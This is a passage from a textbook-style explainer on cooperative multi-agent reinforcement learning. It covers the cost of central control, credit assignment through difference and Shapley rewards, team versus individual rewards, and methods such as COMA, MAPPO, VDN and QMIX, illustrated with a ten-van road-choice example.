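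Acting on the best joint action clearly helped in only one setting, the small grid with faster prey and unlimited stamina. There it cut capture time by 42%, and did so with all ten seeds, but the predators still did not fully meet the standard for coordination. In another small-grid setting it slowed capture by 5.7 steps, and on the large grid it slowed capture by 6% to 15% in every setting.

The likely reason is lack of experience. The small grid has about 280,000 possible arrangements of the four agents, and the large one has 11.3 million. On the large grid, the joint action that joint-execution predators rated best was one they had never tried in that state in 80% to 94% of visits, compared with 14% to 27% on the small grid. All values started at zero and most rewards were negative, so untried actions looked better than those the team had tried.

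Untried actions also tied with one another, so the tie-breaking rule had a large effect. In the usual code, independent Q-learning takes the first of the tied actions, here a move to the right, while central Q-learning picks one at random. With these rules and both sides using the same method, independent learners had shorter capture times in five of the six large-grid settings. When both methods broke ties at random, central learners had shorter times in five of the six. However, central Q-learning also made the prey easier to catch, so the shorter times did not mean better hunting.

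One predator could capture prey alone in every setting, so the study can't show how the methods would compare in a task like the climbing game, where the best outcome requires both agents. Its results are better evidence that even two agents can have too many joint actions to try in the available training time.

### Computing a plan and having the information to use it

A controller also needs the agents' observations when it chooses their actions. If the observations all arrive at once, the controller faces a single-agent problem. This is an ordinary single-agent problem if the observations together reveal the full state. Otherwise it is one with partial observations, which is harder but still familiar.

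In a Dec-POMDP, a central computer works out the plan in advance, but each agent must carry out its part using only what it sees itself. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proved that this problem is NEXP-complete even with two agents, when the number of steps is fixed and smaller than the number of states. The planner in the proof is central, so the difficulty comes entirely from what the agents don't know when they act.

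NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, meaning time that may double whenever the problem grows by one unit. For Dec-POMDPs, the question is whether any joint policy earns at least a given total reward. "Complete" means that this problem is as hard as any in the class. Some problems in NEXP provably have no algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so Dec-POMDPs in general have none either, and faster computers cannot change that.

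Bernstein and colleagues expect the worst cases to take doubly exponential time, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 4 billion for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6. If the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can solve every case, even with a single agent that has partial observations.

The proof takes a puzzle known to be hard, covering a large square grid with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match, and turns it into a problem for two agents. The environment picks two cells at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its cell. The team loses a point if neighbouring cells get tiles that do not match, or if the same cell gets two different tiles. Neither agent knows which cell the other has seen, so they can be sure of avoiding a loss only if they have agreed beforehand on a tiling of the whole grid. A problem with only 40 steps can describe a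 grid of more than a million cells. A controller that saw both cells would need to choose only two suitable tiles, not tile the whole grid.

The same difference appears in smaller problems. With two actions, two possible observations and three steps, each agent has 7 possible observation histories and so 2⁷, or 128, policies, which gives two agents 16,384 combinations. A controller that sees both agents' observations has about 4 trillion policies, but it can work backwards from the last step and choose an action for each history separately. Separate agents cannot do this, because the best action after one agent's history depends on what the other agent would do after every history it might have seen.

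*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) analyses how the difficulty changes when agents with a shared reward can send messages. In its table, P marks problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and PSPACE marks problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory but may take exponential time.

| What the agents observe | No messages, or messages with a cost | Free messages |
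|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the full state | P | P |
| Their combined observations reveal the state | NEXP | P |
| Their combined observations leave part of it hidden | NEXP | PSPACE |

When sending messages carries no penalty, it is optimal for every agent to report everything it sees, since the others can ignore what they do not need. The problem is then as hard as a single-agent one. The polynomial running time is still measured against the size of a problem description that lists every joint action, so the controller for ten vans still has 1,024 joint actions to consider.

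Communication does not reduce the worst-case difficulty when sending messages carries a penalty. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, likewise found that communication left the worst case unchanged in every class of problem they studied. They also found useful classes that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time without a central controller, including some in which agents pursue a set goal and do not affect one another's movements or observations.

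### Communication and failure

Sending observations to a centre takes time. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of two robots moving a box, which could spend their talking time pushing. In the road game, if reporting to the controller and waiting for an answer delays each van by c minutes, the total becomes 75 + 10c minutes. This beats the 91 minutes that result when selfish choices put nine vans on the narrow road if c is below 1.6, but it beats ten vans choosing a road at random only if c is below 0.25, or 15 seconds. If the vans already have a convention that sends five down each road, the controller only delays them.

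A central controller can still require fewer communication links than having every agent talk to every other. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, count n links for a hub and n(n − 1) for direct contact in both directions, so ten vans would need 10 links with a hub and 90 without one. They also note that distance can rule out central control. A signal from Earth takes minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to make many decisions itself.

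The hub is also a single point of failure. Suppose any computer breaks down on 1% of days. If each of the ten vans has its own, at least one van is affected on about 10% of days, but all ten almost never fail together unless they share a fault, such as a software bug. If one central computer runs all ten, the whole fleet stops on 1% of days. The average number of vans out of service is the same, so the choice depends on how much worse it is for the firm to lose every van at once than to lose them one at a time. The firm can reduce that risk by giving the vans a default arrangement to follow when they lose contact with the hub.

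### Knowledge that does not reach the centre

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a more general argument against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He wrote that finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic if a planner had all the relevant facts, but that no single mind has them. Much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which ship has empty space on its next journey. Statistics sent to a central office lump together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for the decision. Hayek concluded that the planner must leave such decisions to "the man on the spot".

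A central controller can choose a worse split when it lacks information about the vans. Suppose that in the road game one van carries an urgent delivery, so each minute of its time costs the firm as much as three minutes of another van's. With this information, the controller sends the urgent van and three others down the narrow road, for a weighted total of 84 minutes. Without it, the controller uses the usual five-five split, and the weighted total is 85 minutes if the urgent van happens to be on the narrow road and 95 if not, or 90 on average.

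Hayek thought that people on the spot need to know how their decisions fit with everyone else's, as well as having local knowledge, and that they can get this information in a very compact form from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its users can see that it costs more and economise without knowing whether a mine closed or someone found a new use for it. His alternative to a planner therefore also depends on communication, though of much less information.

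Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It can turn local knowledge into data that a firm can send to headquarters, and it lets headquarters process more of that data. In their model, joint direction from headquarters multiplies the value of a local manager's extra effort by λ, and α is the share of that value the manager could achieve alone. If there are N managers and headquarters can process information about only K of them, central ownership is sure to be better when

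λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten managers and α = 0.2, λ must exceed about 2.5 if headquarters can follow five of them, but only about 1.24 if it can follow all ten. This condition assumes that the managers are alike and that their knowledge can be transferred. If their knowledge cannot be transferred, local ownership is always better in the model.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite Walmart as evidence that this shift began before modern AI. From 1987, the retailer linked its stores to headquarters by satellite and let central managers decide what each store would stock. This shows that firms centralise decisions when data becomes easier to move, which is consistent with Hayek's argument. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local decision-makers may keep an advantage when a fast response matters, and in rare situations, where a central system has little data to learn from.

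For the delivery firm, Hayek's objection is partly an engineering problem, because a van can report its cargo and has no reason to misreport it if it gets the team reward. But according to Hayek, only individuals know how much their various goals matter to them, and each owner of the ten private cars could get the narrow road more often by exaggerating the urgency of a trip. A coordinator that serves several users at once would have to rely on what they report about their own priorities.

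## Dividing the credit for a shared reward

When no controller assigns the roads, each van has to learn its part from a reward. With the team reward, all ten vans receive the same number each day, so a van that shortened the total gets no more than one that lengthened it. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each agent's actions contributed to a shared outcome. One approach is to give each agent a private reward, chosen so that increasing it also helps the group.

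In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) studied this approach for large systems of learning agents with little central communication. The designer has a measure of how well the whole system performs and must decide what each agent should maximise. Governments face a similar problem when they use laws to change what people gain from their choices, but the designer can choose the agents' goals from scratch, while people already have their own.

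### Two requirements for a private reward

*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* (Tumer and Wolpert, 2003) sets out two requirements for agents' private rewards. Let G(a) be the group's outcome under the joint action a, and gᵢ(a) agent i's private reward. One requirement is that the rewards be factored, meaning that when agent i alone changes its move, the change raises gᵢ exactly when it raises G. If the rewards are factored and every agent has found its best move given the others' moves, no agent can improve G by changing its own move alone.

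The individual reward in the road game is not factored, because a sixth van that takes the narrow road shortens its own trip but raises the total travel time.

The second requirement is learnability, which measures how much an agent's reward depends on its own move compared with everyone else's. For two moves x and y, it is roughly

|average reward for x − average reward for y| / √(average variance of the reward).

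The top line is the signal the agent needs to detect, and the bottom line is the noise, which comes mainly from the other agents. An agent can learn from a noisy reward, but it has to try each move more times.

A team reward is factored by definition, because each agent's reward gᵢ is the same as the shared reward G. But every other agent's moves also affect it, so its learnability usually gets worse as the group grows. Tumer and Wolpert add that a private reward generally cannot be both factored and completely free of noise. The practical aim is therefore to remove as much noise as possible while keeping the reward factored.

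### Difference rewards

A designer can do this by subtracting something from G that the agent cannot affect. Let a₋ᵢ be the moves of all agents except i, and h any function of those moves. The private reward is then

gᵢ(a) = G(a) − h(a₋ᵢ).

If agent i switches from move y to move x while the others stay as they are, its reward changes by

[G(x, a₋ᵢ) − h(a₋ᵢ)] − [G(y, a₋ᵢ) − h(a₋ᵢ)]
= G(x, a₋ᵢ) − G(y, a₋ᵢ).

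The two h terms cancel, so the agent's moves keep the same ranking and the same gaps between them. This also makes the game a potential game with G as its potential. The convergence results for potential games therefore apply, and the agents jointly increase the quantity the designer cares about.

Two choices of h are common. The difference reward with a fixed default action dᵢ is

Wᵢ(a) = G(a) − G(dᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

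Tumer and Wolpert call this the Wonderful Life utility. The default might be to stay still, to do nothing or to be absent altogether. Their other version, the Aristocrat utility, compares the agent's move with an average over all its possible moves:

Aᵢ(a) = G(a) − Σₓ fᵢ(x) G(x, a₋ᵢ),

where fᵢ(x) is the weight on move x, for example the probability that the agent chooses it. Under mild approximations, this version has the highest learnability of any reward of the form G − h. But it requires an estimate of the group's outcome for every move the agent could have made, whereas the fixed-default version needs only one extra outcome.

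### Difference rewards on the two roads

In the road game, G is minus the total travel time. Let the wide road be the default. A van on the wide road then gets a difference reward of zero. When k vans use the narrow road, each of them gets

−[(k − 5)² + 75] + [(k − 6)² + 75] = 11 − 2k.

This is the 10 − k minutes that the van saves by avoiding the wide road, minus the one-minute delay it causes each of the k − 1 others. The first van to enter gets 9 and the fifth gets 1, but a sixth would get −1. Vans therefore stop entering when they are split five and five, which is the best split.

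To compare the noise, suppose that each of the other nine vans independently takes the narrow road with probability 0.8. On average 7.2 of them do, with a standard deviation of 1.2. If m of them are on the narrow road, joining them changes G by 9 − 2m, which averages −5.4. The table gives the result for four rewards. The average in the last row and the learnability column both weight the two roads equally.

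| Reward | Average for the narrow road minus average for the wide road | Standard deviation on the narrow road | Standard deviation on the wide road | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | +1.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Team | −5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Difference, with the wide road as default | −5.4 | 2.4 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Difference from the average of both roads | −5.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4.5 |

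The individual reward is easier to learn from than the team reward, but it favours the wrong road. The other three rewards favour the wide road by the same 5.4 minutes and differ only in their noise. A van that compares its average result on each road needs about 13 times as many tries with the team reward as with the fixed-default difference reward to estimate that gap with the same precision.

The advantage grows with the number of vans. Suppose there are 100 vans, the wide road takes 100 minutes and each of the other vans still takes the narrow road with probability 0.8. The average gap between the roads is 59.4 minutes, but the team reward has a standard deviation of more than 230 on either road. The team reward's learnability falls from 0.9 to 0.25, while that of the fixed-default difference reward rises from 3.2 to 10.6.

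Difference rewards do not solve every coordination problem, because they leave the differences in reward between an agent's moves unchanged. In the climbing game, with c as the default and a partner that acts at random, action a has an average difference reward of −8, action b has −7.33 and action c has 0. Both agents therefore start to favour c, as they did with the shared payoff. Similarly, ten identical vans that all take the narrow road half the time have no reason to change under either reward.

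### Credits that add up to the whole

Difference rewards do not usually add up to the group's gain. At the best split, the five vans on the narrow road get 1 each, although the total is 25 minutes lower than if every van had taken the wide road. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, divides the whole gain among the agents. If the agents switch from their default actions to their actual ones one at a time, an agent's Shapley value is the gain from its own switch, averaged over every possible order.

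In the road game, the jth van to enter the narrow road adds 11 − 2j to G. If k vans enter, each is equally likely to come at any point from first to kth, so its Shapley value is

(1/k) × [9 + 7 + … + (11 − 2k)] = 10 − k.

With five vans on the narrow road, each gets 5 and together they get the full 25. But 10 − k is also the time each van saves for itself, so Shapley credit creates the same incentives as the individual reward and leads to the same crowding. This makes it a poor reward to train on in this game, even though it divides the full gain evenly.

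Shapley credit also takes more computation. With ten agents, the designer generally needs to know the outcomes for all 1,024 subsets of agents. Difference rewards with a fixed default require only 11 outcomes, the actual one and one for each agent with that agent switched to its default. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) avoids this enumeration for teams of language models by removing one agent at a time.

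### Tests with the same learning algorithm

Wolpert and Tumer had reported successes in 1999 on artificial problems such as routing data packets through a network. The 2003 paper was an early test of how private rewards perform as the number of agents grows. Each agent controlled one measuring device with a fixed error and decided whether to include it in a set. Together, the agents tried to choose a set whose average error was as close to zero as possible. All the agents used the same simple learning algorithm, so the comparison isolated the effect of the reward.

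With 100 agents and 200 steps, agents with the team reward had difficulty learning, while those with the Aristocrat reward did best. A greedy search, which kept a new set only if it beat the best so far, came in between. Tumer and Wolpert increased the number of devices to 1,000, which gave more ways for errors to cancel out but also made the problem noisier. The Aristocrat agents' lead over the greedy search grew to as much as a factor of 20. With every other method, including the fixed-default reward, results improved only about as fast as when agents chose at random.

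The fixed-default reward did better than the team reward in a problem of packing items into as few bins as possible. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari had each of 20 agents choose a bin for one item. After 200 steps, agents with the fixed-default reward used 3.5 bins on average, and 64% of their runs came within one bin of the best result. Agents with the team reward used 7.8 bins on average, and none of their runs came that close.

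The choice of default can also matter a lot. In another of their problems, 100 agents each chose three of four music formats, and the group's score depended on how well those choices suited the agents and their neighbours. One version of the difference reward compared each agent's choice with choosing no formats, which resembles the Groves mechanism, a payment scheme from economics. A second version compared it with choosing all four, and Wolpert and colleagues report that this did better by a factor of more than 100. Both versions rank an agent's moves identically, so the second probably did better because it was much easier to learn from.

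Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, repeated the comparison with MAPPO, a widely used modern algorithm. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fought a simulated fire on a 64×64 grid, and each agent chose from 20 combinations of movement and suppression. The study trained eight teams with each reward and tested them on 30 new fires. The burn score measures how long each cell burned, up to a limit, averaged over the map:

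| Reward | Burn score under the main rules | Burn score under modified rules |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| Local reward for treating cells on or next to the fire | 24.7% | 17.5% |
| Difference reward | 20.9% | 11.3% |

The modified rules required ground crews to refill their water and allowed them to start firebreaks from burned ground. Under both sets of rules, the difference reward gave a lower burn score than either alternative in all eight pairs of training runs with the same random seed.

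The local reward also gives each agent feedback on its own actions, so individual feedback alone does not explain the result. The local reward gives an agent credit for treating any cell near the fire, even if the treatment prevents no burning or a teammate has already treated the cell. The difference reward gives an agent credit only for burning that its own treatment prevented.

Under that rule, two crews that treat the same cell in the same way both get no reward, because removing either one would not change the outcome. But if both responded by leaving, the cell would burn. Moghaddasi notes a related problem in tasks that succeed only when several agents act together, where removing one agent often leaves the reward unchanged. An earlier method called D++ deals with this by adding imaginary copies of an agent and measuring how much the outcome would improve.

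### The cost of the counterfactual

Calculating an agent's difference reward requires knowing what the total reward would have been if that agent had acted differently. In the road game, the firm can calculate 11 − 2k from the number of vans on the narrow road, but only because it knows exactly how much each van slows the others. On a real road, it would see only one total per day and could not rerun the same morning with one van moved.

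A designer with a good simulator can use it to test what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Moghaddasi's simulator saves the state of the fire and replays each step without a given agent's treatment. With eight agents, this takes up to eight extra simulated steps for every ordinary one. Both versions have to use the same random events, because otherwise the agent could be credited with a chance difference in how the fire spread. In one test, using separate random events made the variance of the credit 934 times larger. About 47% of the credits were then negative, even though treating a cell can never increase burning in this simulator.

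Each replay also covers only a single step. A firebreak may help most later, when the fire reaches it, but this reward gives the agent no credit for that. The proof that difference rewards preserve the ranking of moves therefore applies here only to immediate effects. On the test fire that Moghaddasi chose in advance, crews trained with this reward tended to put water directly on the flames, which is consistent with a reward for immediate results. Longer replays could credit later effects but would need more computation.

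The COMA method instead learns to estimate the counterfactual from experience. In the wildfire study, credit from a learned critic of this type gave a burn score of 27.0%, no better than the team reward.

Removing an agent's contribution can also create a situation its teammates have never faced. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several models each examine one region of an image and another writes the final report. Omitting one model's findings gave the writer an unfamiliar input, so the change in the report's quality depended partly on how well the writer could compensate. The paper concludes that its shared reward worked well enough without such credits.

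### Lazy agents

A team can do fairly well while one of its members contributes almost nothing. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues called this the lazy agent problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017). They saw it when they trained two agents as a single central learner. Once one agent had learned a useful policy, the other's exploration lowered the team reward, so the second agent learned to do little.

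They give the example of two soccer players whose team reward is the number of goals. If one player becomes the better scorer, a shot by the other usually gives a worse result, so the weaker player learns not to shoot. If the better player scores with 30% of shots and the weaker one with 10%, the team loses 0.2 goals on average each time the weaker player takes a shot that the other could have taken. Avoiding these shots is correct for now, but the weaker player then never gets the practice that might have made it as good.

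A difference reward would not change this, because it still includes the loss of 0.2 goals. It could help with another cause of laziness. *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2023) suggests that agents may become lazy because they cannot tell whether they caused a reward.

Pina and colleagues tested a remedy in *Learning Independently from Causality in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023). Four independent learners moved boxes in a simulated warehouse, and each box needed two carriers. Every agent received 2 points when any pair lifted a box, 5 when a pair delivered one to the right place and −5 when a pair took one to the wrong place. With this team reward, one agent carried almost no boxes in the episode that the researchers examined, but received points for all of them.

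In the alternative version, an agent counted a positive team reward only if it was carrying a box at that step or the one before. All four agents then delivered about the same number of boxes, and the team's total reward was much higher. This method needs no replay, but the designer has to know in advance which agents could have earned each reward. The rule also ignored the penalty for delivering a box to the wrong place, so it changed more than the division of credit.

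Laziness of this kind is different from free-riding that benefits the agent. Suppose four agents receive the same team reward, and one of them could raise it by 2 points by working. If working carries no penalty for that agent, it loses 2 points by staying idle, and better credit assignment could help it learn to work. If working takes 3 points from its own reward, it gains a point by staying idle, even though the four agents together lose 8 − 3 = 5 points. Better information about its contribution would then only make it clearer that the agent benefits from idleness. The designer would have to change how the agent's reward weighs its own losses against the benefits to others. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), for example, adjusts for opportunity costs when it calculates credit.

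### Team rewards and individual rewards in practice

Difference rewards can take a lot of computation, so designers often choose between the team reward and a simpler individual one. Which works better depends largely on how much the agents affect one another.

Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, trained two players to shoot down aliens in the video game Space Invaders, rewarding each player with either its own points or the sum of both players' points. Performance was similar with both rewards, for independent learners and for MAPPO, which uses central training. The players could move past each other and had no need to coordinate, so a policy that was good for one player's score was also good for the team's. With only one teammate, the team reward was also less noisy than it would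 be in a large group.

Agents trained on individual rewards did much worse in inventory control. *An Analysis of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Inventory Control Systems* (Mousa, van de Berg and colleagues, 2023) simulated four-stage supply chains in which one agent at each stage decided how much stock to order. Training was more stable and total profit was significantly higher when every agent's reward was the average profit across the chain than when each agent received only its own stage's profit. This held for both a simple chain and a branched one.

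The stages of a supply chain depend on one another in a way that the Space Invaders players do not. One stage's order is another's sale, and a stage that keeps too little stock can leave the next one unable to serve its customers. Agents with entirely separate policies lost the most when they switched to individual rewards. Agents that used copies of one policy network lost the least, possibly because the shared network learned from every stage's rewards.

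Individual rewards can still help a team when the team reward is rare. In *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared individual and team rewards in tasks where the designers had added individual rewards as guidance. All the methods trained the agents centrally but had them act separately.

| Task | The team reward pays for | The individual reward favours | Result with the individual reward only | Result with the team reward only |
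|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator and prey | Two or more predators hitting the same prey | Being near prey and hitting it | A good but imperfect policy | Almost no learning |
| Finding two landmarks | Two or more agents reaching a landmark together | Being near an undiscovered landmark | Agents find one landmark | No useful policy |
| Joint attack | Three agents reaching one small landmark together | Being near the landmark without colliding | Success becomes rarer late in training | No useful policy |
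| Football | Goals | Good passing, shooting, positioning and possession | Rapid progress, then fewer goals | Slow progress, but one of the two best final results |

In the first three tasks, agents that acted almost at random rarely earned the team reward, so they had almost nothing to learn from. The individual rewards gave them frequent feedback, but following it too closely could harm the team. In the joint attack, the landmark was smaller than the agents, so all three could reach it only by colliding, which the individual reward discouraged. In football, the number of goals began to fall after about 15 million training steps, as the players found ways to earn more individual rewards without scoring.

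Adding the two rewards together did not reliably solve this. In football, early progress was fast, but the final result was worse than with the team reward alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead trained two policies for each agent. One learned from the individual reward and gathered experience, while the other learned from the team reward using that experience. Early in training, the method kept the team policy close to the individual one so that the team policy could learn basic skills. Later, it pulled the individual policy towards the team policy. In football, this method averaged six goals a game within 5 million steps, while the other methods took at least 20 million to do as well. It also gave the best results in the other three tasks.

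### Learning a reward for each agent

Agents can also learn what their individual rewards should be. In *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014) separated two purposes of a reward, measuring how well the team has done and guiding each agent's choices. They still used the team reward to measure performance, but each agent adjusted its own guiding reward to increase the team reward.

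The first task had two agents, one shelter and a supply of food that kept moving. The shelter broke with a probability of 0.3 at each step, so it was best for one agent to stay and repair it while the other gathered food. Each agent planned several steps ahead and could learn one number, a bonus or penalty for visiting places it had not been to recently. In most runs, one agent learned a small bonus, which encouraged it to explore and find food, and the other learned a small penalty, which kept it near the shelter.

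Agents that learned separate rewards did better than agents that used the team reward directly, even when both had the same computing time per decision. They also did slightly better than agents that learned a single reward in common. But in a second task, where two agents had to trap prey in a corner and neither needed a special role, a single learned reward worked better than two separate ones. Both kinds of learned reward still worked better than the original team reward.

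These learned rewards made up for the agents' limited planning. When agents in the shelter task planned as far ahead as the experiment allowed, those using the original team reward divided the work at least as well as those using learned rewards. Liu and colleagues conclude that separate guiding rewards help only agents with such limits. An agent that can foresee how its actions will affect the team has less need for a reward that steers it towards a role.

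## Training together and acting separately

With central training and separate execution, the delivery firm can train its vans together in a simulator and then send them out to act alone. Information from the whole fleet improves each van's learning signal during training, but the vans don't need messages or a controller on the road.

### Critics that see more than the agents

An actor-critic method trains two functions. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return, so that the algorithm can measure whether an attempt went better or worse than expected. The agents need the critic only during training, so it can use information that they will never have.

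Lowe and colleagues introduced the method MADDPG in 2017. It gives each agent a critic that takes the observations and actions of all the agents. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the update. For each recorded step, the algorithm works out every agent's next action from slowly updated copies of their policies. The target for agent i's critic is then

yᵢ = rᵢ + γ Qᵢ′(o′, a′),

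where rᵢ is agent i's own reward, o′ and a′ are all the agents' next observations and actions, and Qᵢ′ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. The critic's estimate moves towards this target, and agent i's policy moves towards actions that the critic rates more highly. Because the other agents' actions are inputs, the critic can attribute a bad result to a teammate's move, which an independent learner cannot do.

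Each added agent lengthens every critic's input, which slows training. *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (2026) keeps the input a fixed size by giving each critic information from only the k nearest agents.

MAPPO uses a simpler critic, which estimates the return V(s) from the overall state and takes no actions as input. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes MAPPO from independent PPO (IPPO) only by the critic's input. IPPO's critic takes only its own agent's observations as input. Both methods train a policy that uses the agent's own observations.

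A better critic mainly reduces the noise in each update. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a central critic can do this by averaging over other agents' actions, which would otherwise add randomness. But more information does not always reduce the noise. In *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied teams that include some agents the designer does not control. They proved that estimates are correct on average with or without those agents' histories, and that adding the histories lowers the variance only under certain conditions.

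### COMA's counterfactual baseline

With MAPPO and a team reward, a single-step task gives every agent the same advantage, the team's result minus V(s). COMA, by Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, gives each agent a separate one. Its critic Q(s, a) estimates the team's return from the state and the joint action, and agent i's advantage is

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σₓ πᵢ(x | hᵢ) Q(s, (x, a₋ᵢ)).

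Here πᵢ(x | hᵢ) is the probability that agent i chooses action x after its history hᵢ. The sum averages over agent i's possible actions while keeping the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ fixed. The full expression is the Aristocrat version of the difference reward, using the critic's estimate instead of the group's actual outcome and weighting each action by the agent's own policy. It therefore needs no default action or extra simulation.

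Suppose each of the ten vans takes the narrow road with probability 0.8, and on one day eight of them do, for a total of 84 minutes. The average total under these policies is 85.6 minutes, so a perfect MAPPO critic gives every van an advantage of +1.6. If one van on the narrow road had taken the wide road instead, the total would have been 79 minutes. That van's COMA baseline is therefore −(0.8 × 84 + 0.2 × 79) = −83, and its advantage is −84 + 83 = −1.

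| Critic | Advantage for a van on the narrow road | Advantage for a van on the wide road |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| COMA | −1.0 | +5.6 |

On this day, eight vans crowded the narrow road, and MAPPO reinforces their choice to take it. Over many days, MAPPO's updates still shift the vans towards the wide road, but COMA's do so immediately.

*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) notes that an algorithm can subtract any baseline that does not depend on the agent's own action without biasing the update. COMA's baseline meets this condition because it averages over that action. Foerster and colleagues designed the critic to take the other agents' actions as input and return one value for each of the agent's own actions. With ten agents and five actions each, the critic returns five values instead of nearly 10 million.

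COMA beat other actor-critic methods in Foerster and colleagues' own tests, but it has done poorly in later comparisons. One plausible reason is that it relies on the critic's estimates for actions the agent didn't take. If the 79 in the example were wrong by several minutes, the advantage could have the wrong sign.

### A joint value from individual values

The second family of methods learns one value function per agent and combines them into an estimate for the team. Value-decomposition networks, or VDN, by Sunehag and colleagues, use a sum:

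Q(h, a) = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ).

Training applies the Q-learning update to the joint value on the left, using the team reward, and passes the error back through the sum to adjust each agent's network. No agent has its own reward, and Qᵢ need not predict any particular reward. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest Qᵢ.

This works only if the agents' separate choices add up to the best joint action:

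argmaxₐ Q(h, a) = (argmax Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)),

where argmax means the action with the highest value. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named this the individual-global-max condition. It also makes training cheaper, because the algorithm can find the best joint action by checking each agent's actions separately. With ten agents and five moves each, that means 50 values.

A sum always meets the condition, but so do other combinations. QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) describe in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, requires only that the joint value never falls when one agent's value rises:

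∂Q/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i.

If every agent chooses the action that maximises its own Qᵢ, no agent can raise the joint value by switching to another action. QMIX combines the individual values in a neural network whose weights cannot be negative. Another network sets those weights from the full state, so the same individual values can combine differently in different situations. The agents do not need either network after training.

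The condition can fail when agents observe different things. Suppose only van 1 learns that the narrow road is closed. The best joint action sends every van down the wide road, but Q₂ depends only on what van 2 has observed, so van 2 cannot change its choice in response to the closure.

### What a sum or a monotone mix can represent

Rashid and colleagues use this payoff table to show the limits of a sum:

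| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Row B** | 1 | 8 |

In any table made by adding a row value to a column value, the two diagonals have the same total. Here they total 0 + 8 = 8 and 1 + 1 = 2, so no sum fits. The closest one, if both agents try every action equally often, is:

| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row A** | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| **Row B** | 2.5 | 6.5 |

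A monotone mix can fit the original table exactly. For example, each agent's value can be 0 for A and 1 for B, with a joint value of 0, 1 or 8 when these add up to 0, 1 or 2.

The sum is still highest for the best joint action, so VDN would choose correctly if this were the only game. The error matters when an earlier decision depends on the estimate. Rashid and colleagues added a first step in which one agent chooses between this game and another that always gives a reward of 7. VDN estimated the value of this game at about 6.5, so the agent chose the other game and the team got 7. With QMIX, the estimate was correct and the team got 8.

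QMIX cannot represent games in which an agent's better action depends on what another agent does at the same time. If the 0 in the first table becomes 2, the column player should choose A when the row player chooses A, and B when the row player chooses B. A monotone mix cannot reproduce this pattern, because it ranks each agent's actions in the same order whatever the others do. The closest monotone fit has 8 in the bottom right cell and 4/3 in the other three, so QMIX would still find the best outcome.

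With harsher penalties, the closest sum can miss the best outcome. If both agents in the climbing game choose at random, it rates c highest for each of them, because it depends on the same averages that mislead independent learners. But each agent would choose a if it valued a at 5.5 and both b and c at 3.5. The sum would then be exactly 11 when both choose a, and at least as high as the true payoff in every other cell.

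Son and colleagues' QTRAN is designed to find values of this kind. It learns an unrestricted joint value and trains the sum of the agents' values to equal that joint value at their preferred joint action and to be at least as high elsewhere. QTRAN solved a small matrix game in which VDN and QMIX failed. This training is difficult on larger tasks, and Rashid and colleagues found that QTRAN barely beat independent Q-learning on fairly easy StarCraft scenarios.

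In the road game, each van's better road also depends on what the others choose, so a monotone mix can't represent all the totals. If every van chooses at random, a van's expected total is the same on either road, so the best-fitting sum assigns both roads equal value. But if five particular vans already tend to take the narrow road, a sum fitted to that experience assigns the narrow road a higher value for those five and the wide road a higher value for the rest. Value decomposition can therefore keep a good split once the vans have begun to differ, but the initial difference has to come from something else.

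### One network for many agents

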